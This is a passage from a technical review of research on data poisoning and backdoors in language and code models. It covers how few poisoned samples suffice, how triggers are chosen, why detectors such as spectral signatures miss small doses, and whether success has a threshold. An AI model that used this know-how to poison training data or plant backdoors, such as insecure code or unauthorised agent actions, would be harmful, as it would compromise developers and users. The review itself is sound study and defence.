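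Five samples were enough for CodeT5+ if training stopped at the right moment, so nine is not a minimum even for these models. A developer who stops early to avoid over-training could therefore end up with a stronger backdoor than one who completes all ten epochs.

### Longer and rarer triggers

Longer triggers needed less poison. Wang and colleagues added one to ten tokens to a fixed piece of dead code. With five poisoned samples, CodeT5+'s average success rate was 2.4% for triggers with one to five extra tokens and 29.6% for those with six to ten. Adding just one more token made no reliable difference.

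A word's rarity had a weaker effect. The team tried 96 different words in the same position in the trigger, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training functions. They used a batch size of four here to keep success rates from bunching near 100%. The correlation between a word's frequency and the attack's success was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART. Even for PLBART, frequency accounts for only about 16% of the variation in success (the square of 0.40).

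Symbols that never occurred in the training data worked better as triggers. The researchers tested six of them on each model, and 17 of the 18 backdoors beat the average success rate for that experiment. Sixteen of the 18 never misfired on clean code, and the other two misfired once each. The rarity of these symbols could also help a defender, because a string that appears in only a few of thousands of functions is easy to search for. Wang and colleagues recommend checking rare tokens and long suspicious passages first.

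### Would larger models respond in the same way?

CodeT5 and PLBART date from 2021 and CodeT5+ from 2023, and all three are small by current standards. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) used a version of CodeT5+ with 220 million parameters. The target output is also easy to learn because it is a single fixed sentence. A model must learn more than that to write working but insecure code, so the three-to-nine range cannot be assumed to hold for a modern coding assistant.

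There is some evidence that a few dozen poisoned files can affect another kind of model. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeGen, the completion model Aghakhani and colleagues had used, on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones (0.025%). They tried seven versions of the poison on three security flaws, and the models wrote the attacker's code for 35% to 89% of the target prompts. An eighth version, based on TrojanPuzzle, reached only 17% to 23% even with 140 poisoned files. All eight versions used a comment as the trigger.

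This makes it less likely that sensitivity to about 20 samples is limited to summarisation. But the CodeGen models are also several years old, and Gao and colleagues did not publish success rates for smaller doses, so their work does not show at what dose the success rate starts to rise.

### Can a developer find so few samples?

Spectral signatures is a common way to look for poison in training data. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, records the model's internal representation of each sample as a list of numbers, and finds the direction in which these lists vary most. Poisoned samples should lie far out in that direction because they share a trigger, so the developer discards the samples with the highest scores:

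$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

R(xⱼ) is the representation of sample j, R̄ is the average over all samples, and v is the direction of greatest variation.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on two of their datasets, one with 8 poisoned samples in 10,000 and one with 20 in 300,000. Each dose had produced a backdoor that worked more than half the time in at least one model. The method detected none of the poisoned samples in either dataset. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of the samples it flagged were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 1%.

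A low poisoning rate makes the method's task harder because the poisoned samples add less variation to the data. If they lie at a distance d from the clean average and make up a fraction ε of the data, they add about εd² to the variation in that direction. Lowering the rate from 1% to 0.08% reduces this contribution by a factor of 12.5, and lowering it from 1% to 20 samples in 300,000 reduces it by a factor of 150. The variation from ordinary differences between functions is then much larger than the contribution from the poisoned samples.

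The test was also strict. Following earlier work, Wang and colleagues flagged only one and a half times as many samples as they had poisoned, or 12 in the smaller dataset and 30 in the larger. A real developer would not know how many samples were poisoned and could discard many more. When Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) discarded 10% or 15% of their training data in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, the quality of the models' summaries changed by less than one BLEU point on average.

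Le and colleagues also found that the method's results depend strongly on its settings. At a 1% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate after cleaning was 10.8% when they scored samples along ten or more directions, but 97.8% with three or fewer. Wang and colleagues describe scoring by the top direction, which may be a poor choice at low doses. But Le and colleagues tested no rate below 1%, so it is unclear whether using more directions would have caught the 8 samples.

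Because the dose-response curve is steep, removing only part of a small dose of poison can be enough to prevent its effect. In the main experiment, removing five of the eight poisoned samples would have left three, a dose that had no effect. With 1,000 poisoned samples, a developer would have to remove 997 to get down to three.

This may explain why, in Le and colleagues' tests at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the share of the poison that the method removed was almost unrelated to whether the backdoor survived. If a developer discards 15% of a dataset that is 10% poisoned, and that removes nine-tenths of the poison, about 1.2% of the remaining data is still poisoned. In their tests, a 1% rate was already enough for a success rate of 100%.

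Le and colleagues also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% rate. Even with their improved settings, the fixed trigger still worked every time after cleaning, the grammar trigger worked half the time, and a trigger adapted to each function worked 12.5% of the time. These differences may not be reliable, because all their results for this model are multiples of 12.5%, as they would be if there were eight triggered tests.

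Poisoned samples without a trigger are even harder to find, because nothing marks them as a group. Improta tested three detection methods on an extended version of the dataset Cotroneo and colleagues used: an ordinary security scanner, spectral signatures, and a related method that groups samples by the neurons they activate. All three struggled to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

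### Tracing poison from a harmful completion

Gao and colleagues designed CodeTracer for developers who already know that a model has written harmful code. It needs the training data, the prompt and the harmful completion. First, a general-purpose language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour. A smaller model then compares the harmful code with every function in the training data and selects the 500 most similar files. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of these files for the described behaviour.

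CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files mixed in with 80,000 clean ones in each of the 24 combinations of attack and flaw. It wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files. Gao and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct after rounding. But most of the tests had only 20 poisoned files, so more than half of the files flagged in those tests were clean. These errors would matter a lot if the developer wanted to accuse whoever had contributed the files, but they hardly matter if the developer only wants to delete them. After the team removed the flagged files, attack success fell to 3% or less.

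CodeTracer also worked in a pool of 8 million clean files with the same amount of poison, where it missed no more than 2% of the poison. It passes only 500 files to the final step, so one search can raise at most 500 false alarms, however large the pool, and cannot recover all the poison from an attack that used more than 500 files. CodeTracer missed 2% to 5% of the poison that the team designed specifically to evade it.

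Methods that screen the data without such a lead did far worse on the same poison. Gao and colleagues made this comparison using one flaw, an unsafe way of building web pages. The code scanner CodeQL missed 47% to 100% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack, and a language model asked to spot poison missed 62% to 89%.

CodeTracer does better because it has an easier task. It starts with an example of the harmful output and searches for files that resemble it. A poisoned file resembles that output just as closely whether the dataset contains nineteen other poisoned files or a thousand. A developer who screens a dataset has to decide whether it contains any poison without knowing what the poison would do, and the statistical traces of a backdoor get fainter as the poisoning rate falls.

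However, a file can resemble the behaviour without having caused it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* cautions that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, so the low false positive rate is informative only if the clean files included enough innocent examples of them. The article also notes that the tool relies on GPT-4.1 for two of its three steps. This seems a smaller problem, because Gao and colleagues got miss rates of 4% or less with five other language models, including one from a different developer.

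CodeTracer also depends on honest reports. Someone who submitted a fabricated completion could lead a developer to delete good training data, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports first. A weak or well-hidden backdoor might produce no reports for CodeTracer to work from, because nobody uses the trigger or recognises the resulting code as harmful.

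## Does the share of poisoned samples matter, or their number?

For a backdoor with an unusual trigger, the number of poisoned samples matters far more than their share of the training data. If the poisoned samples have no trigger and compete with clean examples of the same task, their share of all the examples of that task probably matters more. Good experimental evidence supports the first claim, though little of it concerns insecure code. The second claim rests mostly on reasoning about how training works.

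### The older assumption

Until recently, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the attacker controlled 0.1%. This assumption makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more data and the attacker needs more poison to reach the same percentage. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poison would have to grow in proportion to the model's size. The table assumes 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

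| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

An attacker might be able to poison as much as 0.1% of a training corpus. Souly and colleagues mention an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. But planting 250 documents is much easier than planting 155,000.

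### A fixed number of documents in pretraining

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training data grew. They trained models of the four sizes in the table from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

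The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it after pretraining, without fine-tuning. They had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100 at every model size. With 250, the average increase in perplexity at the end of training was above 200. If the effect depended on the share of poisoned documents, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the effect of 250 on the smallest. But the smallest model had by far the highest share of poison, and its perplexity rose latest and least. In charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK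 AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, its final increase is about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the other three models.

The same charts show how many poisoned documents each model had been trained on when the gibberish began: about 150 to 250 for the smallest model, 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 100 to 125 for the two largest. So the number was only roughly constant, and it fell somewhat as models grew.

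This makes the comparison between sizes harder to interpret. The 13-billion-parameter model saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest one, which may have diluted the poison, but it may also have learned more from each document. These two effects could partly cancel out. The runs with half and double the usual data avoid this problem because the clean data varies fourfold while the model stays the same. In those runs too, the gibberish began after about the same number of poisoned documents.

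### Changing the poisoning rate in Pythia

Souly and colleagues then tested a wider range of poisoning rates on Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints saved throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger.

Over 300 training steps, the researchers tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% of samples. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. Reaching that number took fifty times as much data at the lowest rate as at the highest.

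The model needed more poisoned samples in total to reach the same success rate when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. The team used batches of 1,024 samples. Poisoned batches were 10%, 25% or 50% poison, and the team used one at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given share, the spacing hardly affected how many poisoned samples the model needed.

Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. A batch with 500 poisoned samples produces one update, while the same samples spread over five batches contribute to five. In another test that fits this explanation, they trained on batches made entirely of poison, and the backdoor worked well after four. Those four batches held about 4,100 samples, far more than 250, but produced only four updates. It made no difference whether the model had already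 trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, provided the learning rate (the size of each update) was the same.

If an attacker scatters a few hundred poisoned documents through a huge corpus, two will rarely land in the same batch. The density of poisoned samples therefore matters more for small fine-tuning sets, where one batch can easily contain several.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 samples

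Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned samples, the attack's success rate was about the same with 1,000 clean samples as with 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, although the attack took more poisoned samples on that model.

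The team also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. For most of the poisoned-sample counts they tested in the largest dataset, they did just one run, so they could have missed a modest increase in the number needed as datasets grow. The curves they fitted to their fine-tuning results include a very weak dependence on dataset size.

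A separate team, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), has since reached a similar conclusion in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model that can operate other programs, to take an unauthorised action when a trigger was present. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned samples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model took the action on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

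No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples met that standard, even when almost half of the dataset was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned samples. When the researchers grouped the runs by poisoned share instead, they found no steady trend.

This is good evidence that a high share cannot make up for a low count. It is weaker evidence that clean data does nothing to stop an attack, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance also had a large effect near the boundary, where four runs with the same numbers of samples but different random seeds ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

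The ratio of poisoned to clean samples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned samples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The clean samples apparently taught the model not to misbehave when the trigger was absent, without weakening its response to the trigger.

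### Learning rate and the position of the poison

The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate when training GPT-3.5-turbo on a dataset of 1,000 samples that included the German backdoor. Raising the rate from the lowest setting to the highest, a sixteenfold increase, cut the number of poisoned samples needed for more than 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer at higher learning rates. This makes sense, since each poisoned sample changes the model more when the learning rate is higher.

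The position of the poisoned samples mattered too. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when they were spread throughout the data. Putting them all at the start was mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Putting them all at the end worked well with 100 poisoned samples or more, as long as the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, as it does in many training runs, poisoned samples at the end had little effect because the last updates were tiny.

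One result suggests that the amount of clean data can matter. Twenty poisoned samples at the end of a 10,000-sample dataset did not create a backdoor, but the same number at the start created one that later training did not completely remove. With a 1,000-sample dataset, the attacker needed fewer poisoned samples at the end than with 10,000. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison afterwards, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. An attacker who posts material online usually cannot choose when a model will train on it, so the experiments that mixed poisoned samples in randomly are more realistic.

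### Why the number could matter more

A simplified account of training suggests why the count could dominate. Let $q$ be the probability that a model gives the attacker's output in some situation. Suppose the training data contains $p$ poisoned examples of that situation and $c$ clean examples that show a different output. Under the standard training objective, a poisoned example raises $q$ with a force proportional to $1-q$, and a clean example lowers it with a force proportional to $q$. The two balance when

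$$p(1-q) = cq, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{p}{p+c}$$

This formula does not include the total size of the dataset. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, $c$ is zero, and training moves $q$ towards 1 however many unrelated samples the dataset contains. Whether $q$ gets close to 1 then depends on the number and size of the poisoned updates, which would explain why the poison count and the learning rate matter so much.

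In real models, though, training on one situation also changes how the model behaves in others, so unrelated clean data could gradually erase what it learned from a poisoned document. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents were enough even though they were about a billion tokens apart on average. Much of what the model learned from one document must have lasted until the next.

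Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a more formal explanation. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, and work out how strong a trigger must be for a given success rate. If the poisoned share is $\pi$, the required strength $\alpha$ follows one of two rules:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(fixed features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}$$

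Features are the patterns a model uses to tell inputs apart. Modern networks learn their features during training, so the second rule should describe them better. If the share of poisoned samples falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong under the first rule but only about three times as strong under the second.

This helps explain why low shares are less of an obstacle than one might expect, but not why the number of poisoned samples needed would stay constant. From Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22. Even under the second rule, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong to make up for that, yet the team used the same trigger throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it can describe the share of poisoned samples but not their number.

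### When the share should matter

The simple formula gives a different result when clean data teaches the opposite response to the same input, because $c$ then grows with the dataset. With 250 poisoned examples and 250 clean ones, $q$ is 50%. With 2,250 clean examples it is 10%, and with 22,500 it is about 1%. If the dataset doubles in size, the attacker has to double the number of poisoned examples to keep $q$ the same.

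An attacker who wants insecure code in response to ordinary requests faces this problem. An attacker whose trigger is common in clean code, such as a popular import line, faces it to a lesser degree.

Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models with 90 or 180 samples, then fine-tuned them further on examples that opposed the backdoor, which were German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. By contrast, tens of thousands of unrelated clean samples had hardly affected how much poison the attack needed.

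The experiments on insecure code have not directly tested whether the share or the number of poisoned samples matters. Aghakhani and colleagues' attack on path traversal worked almost as well after they tripled the training set. This is only weak evidence that the share does not matter even without an artificial trigger, because secure examples of that task were so rare that the larger set probably contained only about 90 of them, fewer than the 160 poisoned files. A task with thousands of secure examples would be a better test.

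Dilution does sometimes seem to defeat a backdoor with a trigger, as when Wang and colleagues put their 20 poisoned samples into the full Java training set. The simple formula does not explain this, because the clean data contained almost nothing that opposed the trigger. Twenty samples may have been so close to the minimum that a little forgetting was enough to make the backdoor fail.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison that has no trigger, using models trained on planted public comments that favour one of two rival entities. Without poison, a 65-million-parameter model preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. At a given share, the shift was about the same in larger models.

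For general damage to a model, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised perplexity on clean text. The increase was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. Both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues also prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, $a$ should be 2, so a tenth of the poisoned share would cause a hundredth of the increase in perplexity. In their experiments, $a$ was not a whole number.

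Both studies found gradual effects, as one would expect when poisoned samples compete with clean data. But neither shows that the effect depends on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number, because raising the share in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn from fewer examples, this could offset the dilution of poisoned samples in their larger training sets. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) provided early evidence that they do. In that study, 100 poisoned samples taught models to misclassify certain texts, and a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified them more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

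Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught them political bias. The third was meant to plant a backdoor that made the models write secure web code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and code open to cross-site scripting if it gave 2025.

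Larger models learned the first two behaviours more readily. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction, but it was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.13 after five epochs). If Bowen and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, the score would rise by about 0.09 from the smallest model to the largest, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When the researchers left out Gemma-2, a model family from Google, the trend for code became statistically significant after the first epoch. Larger versions of Gemma-2 seemed harder to poison in the other two experiments, but the evidence for code was unclear. The researchers singled out this family after seeing the results, so the analysis without it deserves less weight.

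Most of the OpenAI models tested did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was poisoned. One possible reason is that the clean examples, of which there were at least 4,900 to at most 100 poisoned ones, were all secure answers to the same kind of request. Only the year in the prompt distinguished the clean requests from the poisoned ones, so a model had to learn that the year mattered before it could treat them differently. Pallakonda and colleagues also used a date as their trigger and paired it with similar clean requests, which may help to explain why they needed at least 750 poisoned samples.

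Every dataset in Bowen and colleagues' experiments had 5,000 examples, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share matters. They do suggest that larger models will not generally be harder to poison.

### More complex behaviour and larger datasets

Gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests are all simple behaviours, and none involves writing insecure code. Anthropic describes code backdoors as an open question and notes that earlier researchers found them harder to create than gibberish backdoors. The number of poisoned samples also ranges across experiments from 50–90 for the German backdoor to about 1,000 for the unauthorised action. Even if a fixed number of samples is enough to make a model write insecure code, that number may be well above 250.

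*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives some support for this. The researchers tried to make agents run an attacker's command after a trigger. They tested three model sizes, trained on 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens from smallest to largest. At all three sizes, 250 poisoned documents had no effect. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest.

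Neither a constant count nor a falling share would produce this pattern. But each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. When the team poisoned 0.1% of the data, three runs of the largest model with the same kind of trigger ended at 3.8% to 20%. These models had also gone through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, unlike the ones that Souly and colleagues trained to produce gibberish.

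Commercial-scale training sets are also much larger than those in any of these experiments. The K2 Team's largest model, for example, was pretrained on 58 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues' largest. In a corpus of that size, 250 poisoned documents would be about 60 billion tokens apart, and a model might forget much more between one poisoned document and the next.

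## Is there a threshold?

Backdoors can appear over a very narrow range of doses, but there is no good evidence that they suddenly appear at a particular dose. The best-measured curves are steep and smooth. Some reported jumps could come from how researchers scored the model or how widely they spaced their doses. General damage to a model seems to grow gradually, starting at small doses. Whether there is a threshold for insecure code is mostly an open question, because few researchers have tested low doses closely enough.

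### What a threshold would look like

In the strictest sense, a threshold means that poisoned data has no effect below a certain amount and a large effect just above it. Poisoned data comes in whole samples, so the closest anyone could come to observing this is seeing one extra sample reliably take an attack from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

A true threshold can look much like a steep but smooth curve on a chart. The difference matters to a developer who filters training data, because poison that gets through the filter is harmless if the amount stays below a true threshold. If the curve is smooth, that poison still works occasionally, which may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

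An apparent threshold can also be an artefact of how the effect was tested. A pass-or-fail measure can turn a small change in the model into a large change in the score, and a wide gap between two tested doses can make a gradual change look sudden. For example, in pretraining, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, but the effect could have increased gradually or suddenly between those doses.

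To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to test closely spaced doses, ideally one poisoned sample apart, across the range where the attack's success rate rises. It would help to record the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's output, not only whether the output appeared. Each dose would also need many training runs, because averaging can make abrupt switches look like a gradual rise. If half the runs at a dose end at 0% and half at 100%, the average is 50%.

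Experiments with larger models and datasets would further test whether the rise in attack success is a phase transition. In physics, phase transitions such as freezing become sharper as the system grows. If attack success rises over an equally wide range of poisoned data amounts at every scale, the rise is probably not a phase transition.

### A curve fitted to fine-tuning results

Souly and colleagues fitted equations to three of their experiments. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they taught to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the result was

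$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count. With no poison the exponent is −1, so the attack success rate is 0.86 divided by $n$, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned sample shrinks the exponent by 14%, and the success rate climbs towards a ceiling of 86%. Solving the equation for $\beta$ gives the number of poisoned samples needed for a chosen success rate:

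| Dataset size | 10% success | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 17 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 19 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 20 | 34 |

The success rate on this curve rises without a sudden jump as the number of poisoned samples grows. In a dataset of 1,000 samples, three poisoned ones give a success rate of about 1%. The curve is steepest at around 13 poisoned samples, where one more raises the success rate by about five percentage points.

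The midpoint hardly depends on the size of the dataset. A hundred times as much data raises it from 17 poisoned samples to 20, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. If the equation held for a billion samples, the midpoint would be only 24, although the experiments give no reason to trust it that far.

The rise from 10% to 80% takes about 22 more poisoned samples at every dataset size, so it doesn't sharpen with more data the way a phase transition would. Those 22 samples are about 2% of the smallest dataset but 0.02% of the largest, so on a chart plotted against poisoning rate, the same rise looks a hundred times steeper for the largest dataset.

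### How far to trust the equations

Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which software combines basic mathematical operations until it finds a simple formula that fits the data. They describe the resulting formulas as trends rather than laws. Many formulas give similar values over the range they studied, and adding or removing a few data points, or allowing different operations, could produce a different formula.

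The method also made a smooth result likely, because the software could use addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, which produce smooth curves much more readily than steps. The team asked for formulas that included the dataset size, $n$, so its appearance in the Llama equation is weak evidence that size matters.

The close fit is better evidence against a threshold. The Llama equation's average error was 0.7 percentage points. A sudden jump would have caused larger errors at nearby doses, provided the team tested enough of them.

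The printed equation for GPT-3.5-turbo, which learned to answer in German after a trigger, does not reproduce the experiment it describes:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

The equation gives 80% success at 32 poisoned samples in the smallest dataset and 37 in the largest, but the actual runs needed between 50 and 90. Rounding could explain much of the gap. Any number from 0.85 to 0.95 rounds to 0.9, and across that range the 80% point in the smallest dataset moves from about 20 samples to about 65. The equation is therefore useful for describing the shape of the curve, but not for estimating how many poisoned samples an attack needs.

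The experiment could not have revealed a very sharp threshold, because most doses were ten poisoned samples apart. Souly and colleagues ran extra repeats with 30 to 60 poisoned samples in the smallest dataset because the results varied more at those doses.

Their third equation, for the Pythia pretraining experiments, does not include the dataset size at all:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

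$\beta$ probably means the number of batches made up entirely of poison. The equation then gives a success rate of about 90% after four batches, which agrees with the experiment. If $\beta$ meant single samples, two of them would give a success rate of nearly 50%, which is far too high for those experiments.

### When runs at the same dose disagree

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar rise in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper's percentages imply a dataset of about 550 examples.

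The three reported thresholds are points on a single curve, along which the attack's success rate rises with the number of poisoned samples. With 15 poisoned samples, the attack worked more often than chance could explain. With 19 it worked about half the time, and with 23 more than 90% of the time. The threshold therefore depends on the success rate chosen to define it.

Results varied widely across random seeds between 15 and 23 samples, but were mostly consistent by 23. Each run may therefore switch abruptly, at a number of samples that depends on its seed. The average across runs would then still rise smoothly.

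The larger experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues provides some evidence against the idea that a backdoor works like a switch. One of their four runs with the same dose but different seeds ended at a success rate of 23%, so a backdoor can form partially. A histogram of success rates from many runs at a single dose would be more convincing. If the backdoor works like a switch, most runs should end near 0% or 100%.

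Where the rise occurred also depended on the model. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, at most 15 poisoned samples were enough for a reliable backdoor. The midpoint of the rise came at a poisoning rate below 1%, or at most five samples if the dataset was the same size. So even if a threshold existed, a developer could not take it from a study of another model.

### How scoring can create a jump

Wang and colleagues saw attack success rise from about zero to above 80% between poisoning rates of 0.03% and 0.09%, which is steeper than the Llama curve. Part of that steepness may come from how they scored the models.

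A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Suppose that, after the trigger, the model gives the first word of an honest summary a probability of 60% and the first word of the attacker's sentence 40%. Greedy decoding then never produces the attacker's sentence. If another poisoned sample or two raises the 40% to 51%, greedy decoding always starts the attacker's sentence. This increase of 11 percentage points may raise the measured success on that input from 0% to 100%.

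Different inputs would cross the 50% line at different doses, so the success rate over thousands of test functions should rise gradually. But the test functions all contain similar triggers and are meant to produce the same false summary, so many of them may cross at almost the same dose.

Exact matching makes the rise steeper still when the program samples words according to their probabilities, because an output counts only if it contains the whole eleven-word false summary. If the model chose each word correctly 80% of the time, it would produce the full summary only 9% of the time. That figure would rise to 57% at 95% per word, and to about 90% at 99% per word.

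### A partial test with temperature

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments bears on this explanation. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most probable tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $p_i$ is the chance of choosing it, and $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

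At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or five samples in 10,000, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 lowered attack success for every model and every kind of trigger. It nearly halved the success of fixed and grammar triggers on CodeT5. At rates of 0.5% and 5%, the same increase changed success by less than one percentage point, and every backdoor still worked more than 94% of the time. A change that small over an eleven-word sentence requires the model to give each word a probability of about 99.9%.

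A related experiment limited the model's choice to the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. At the 0.05% rate, success fell as $k$ rose from 1 to 50, and on average about half of that drop occurred between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. Apparently, there was often one other token close in probability to the attacker's.

These results suggest that the probability of the false summary was still intermediate with five poisoned samples and close to its maximum with fifty. If the models had learned the backdoor completely for some inputs and not at all for others, temperature should have made little difference at any number of poisoned samples.

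This explanation is an inference, since Wang and colleagues reported success rates and not the underlying probabilities. They also varied the temperature at only one dose in the steep part of the curve, so the probability itself may rise sharply there. The explanation applies to their main results only if those came from greedy or near-greedy decoding.

A simple way to check this is to sample at random from the model trained with three poisoned samples, where the measured success was about zero. The attacker's sentence should sometimes appear. If it does, a developer who tests models with greedy decoding could miss a weak backdoor that users would occasionally activate.

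### Wide gaps between doses

The clearest suggestion of a threshold comes from image classifiers. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) describe "almost a phase transition" at a poisoning rate of around 0.002. They poisoned some of the training images in two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), by adding a small patch and changing the labels.

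| Poisoning rate | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The rates in their results are percentages, so "0.002" means 0.002%, or one image in 50,000. For traffic signs, success rises from 1.5% to 87.8% at the next dose, which is five times as large. A smooth curve can also rise a long way over a fivefold increase. On the Llama curve for 1,000 samples, for example, going from 6 poisoned samples to 30 raises the success rate from 5% to 80%. The photographs give even less reason to suspect a threshold, because the attack already worked 69% of the time at the lowest dose tested.

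The rate also understates how many different poisoned images the models were trained on, because Esfandiari and colleagues apparently chose new images to poison in every epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 0.002% means about one poisoned image per epoch, or roughly 200 different ones over 200 epochs.

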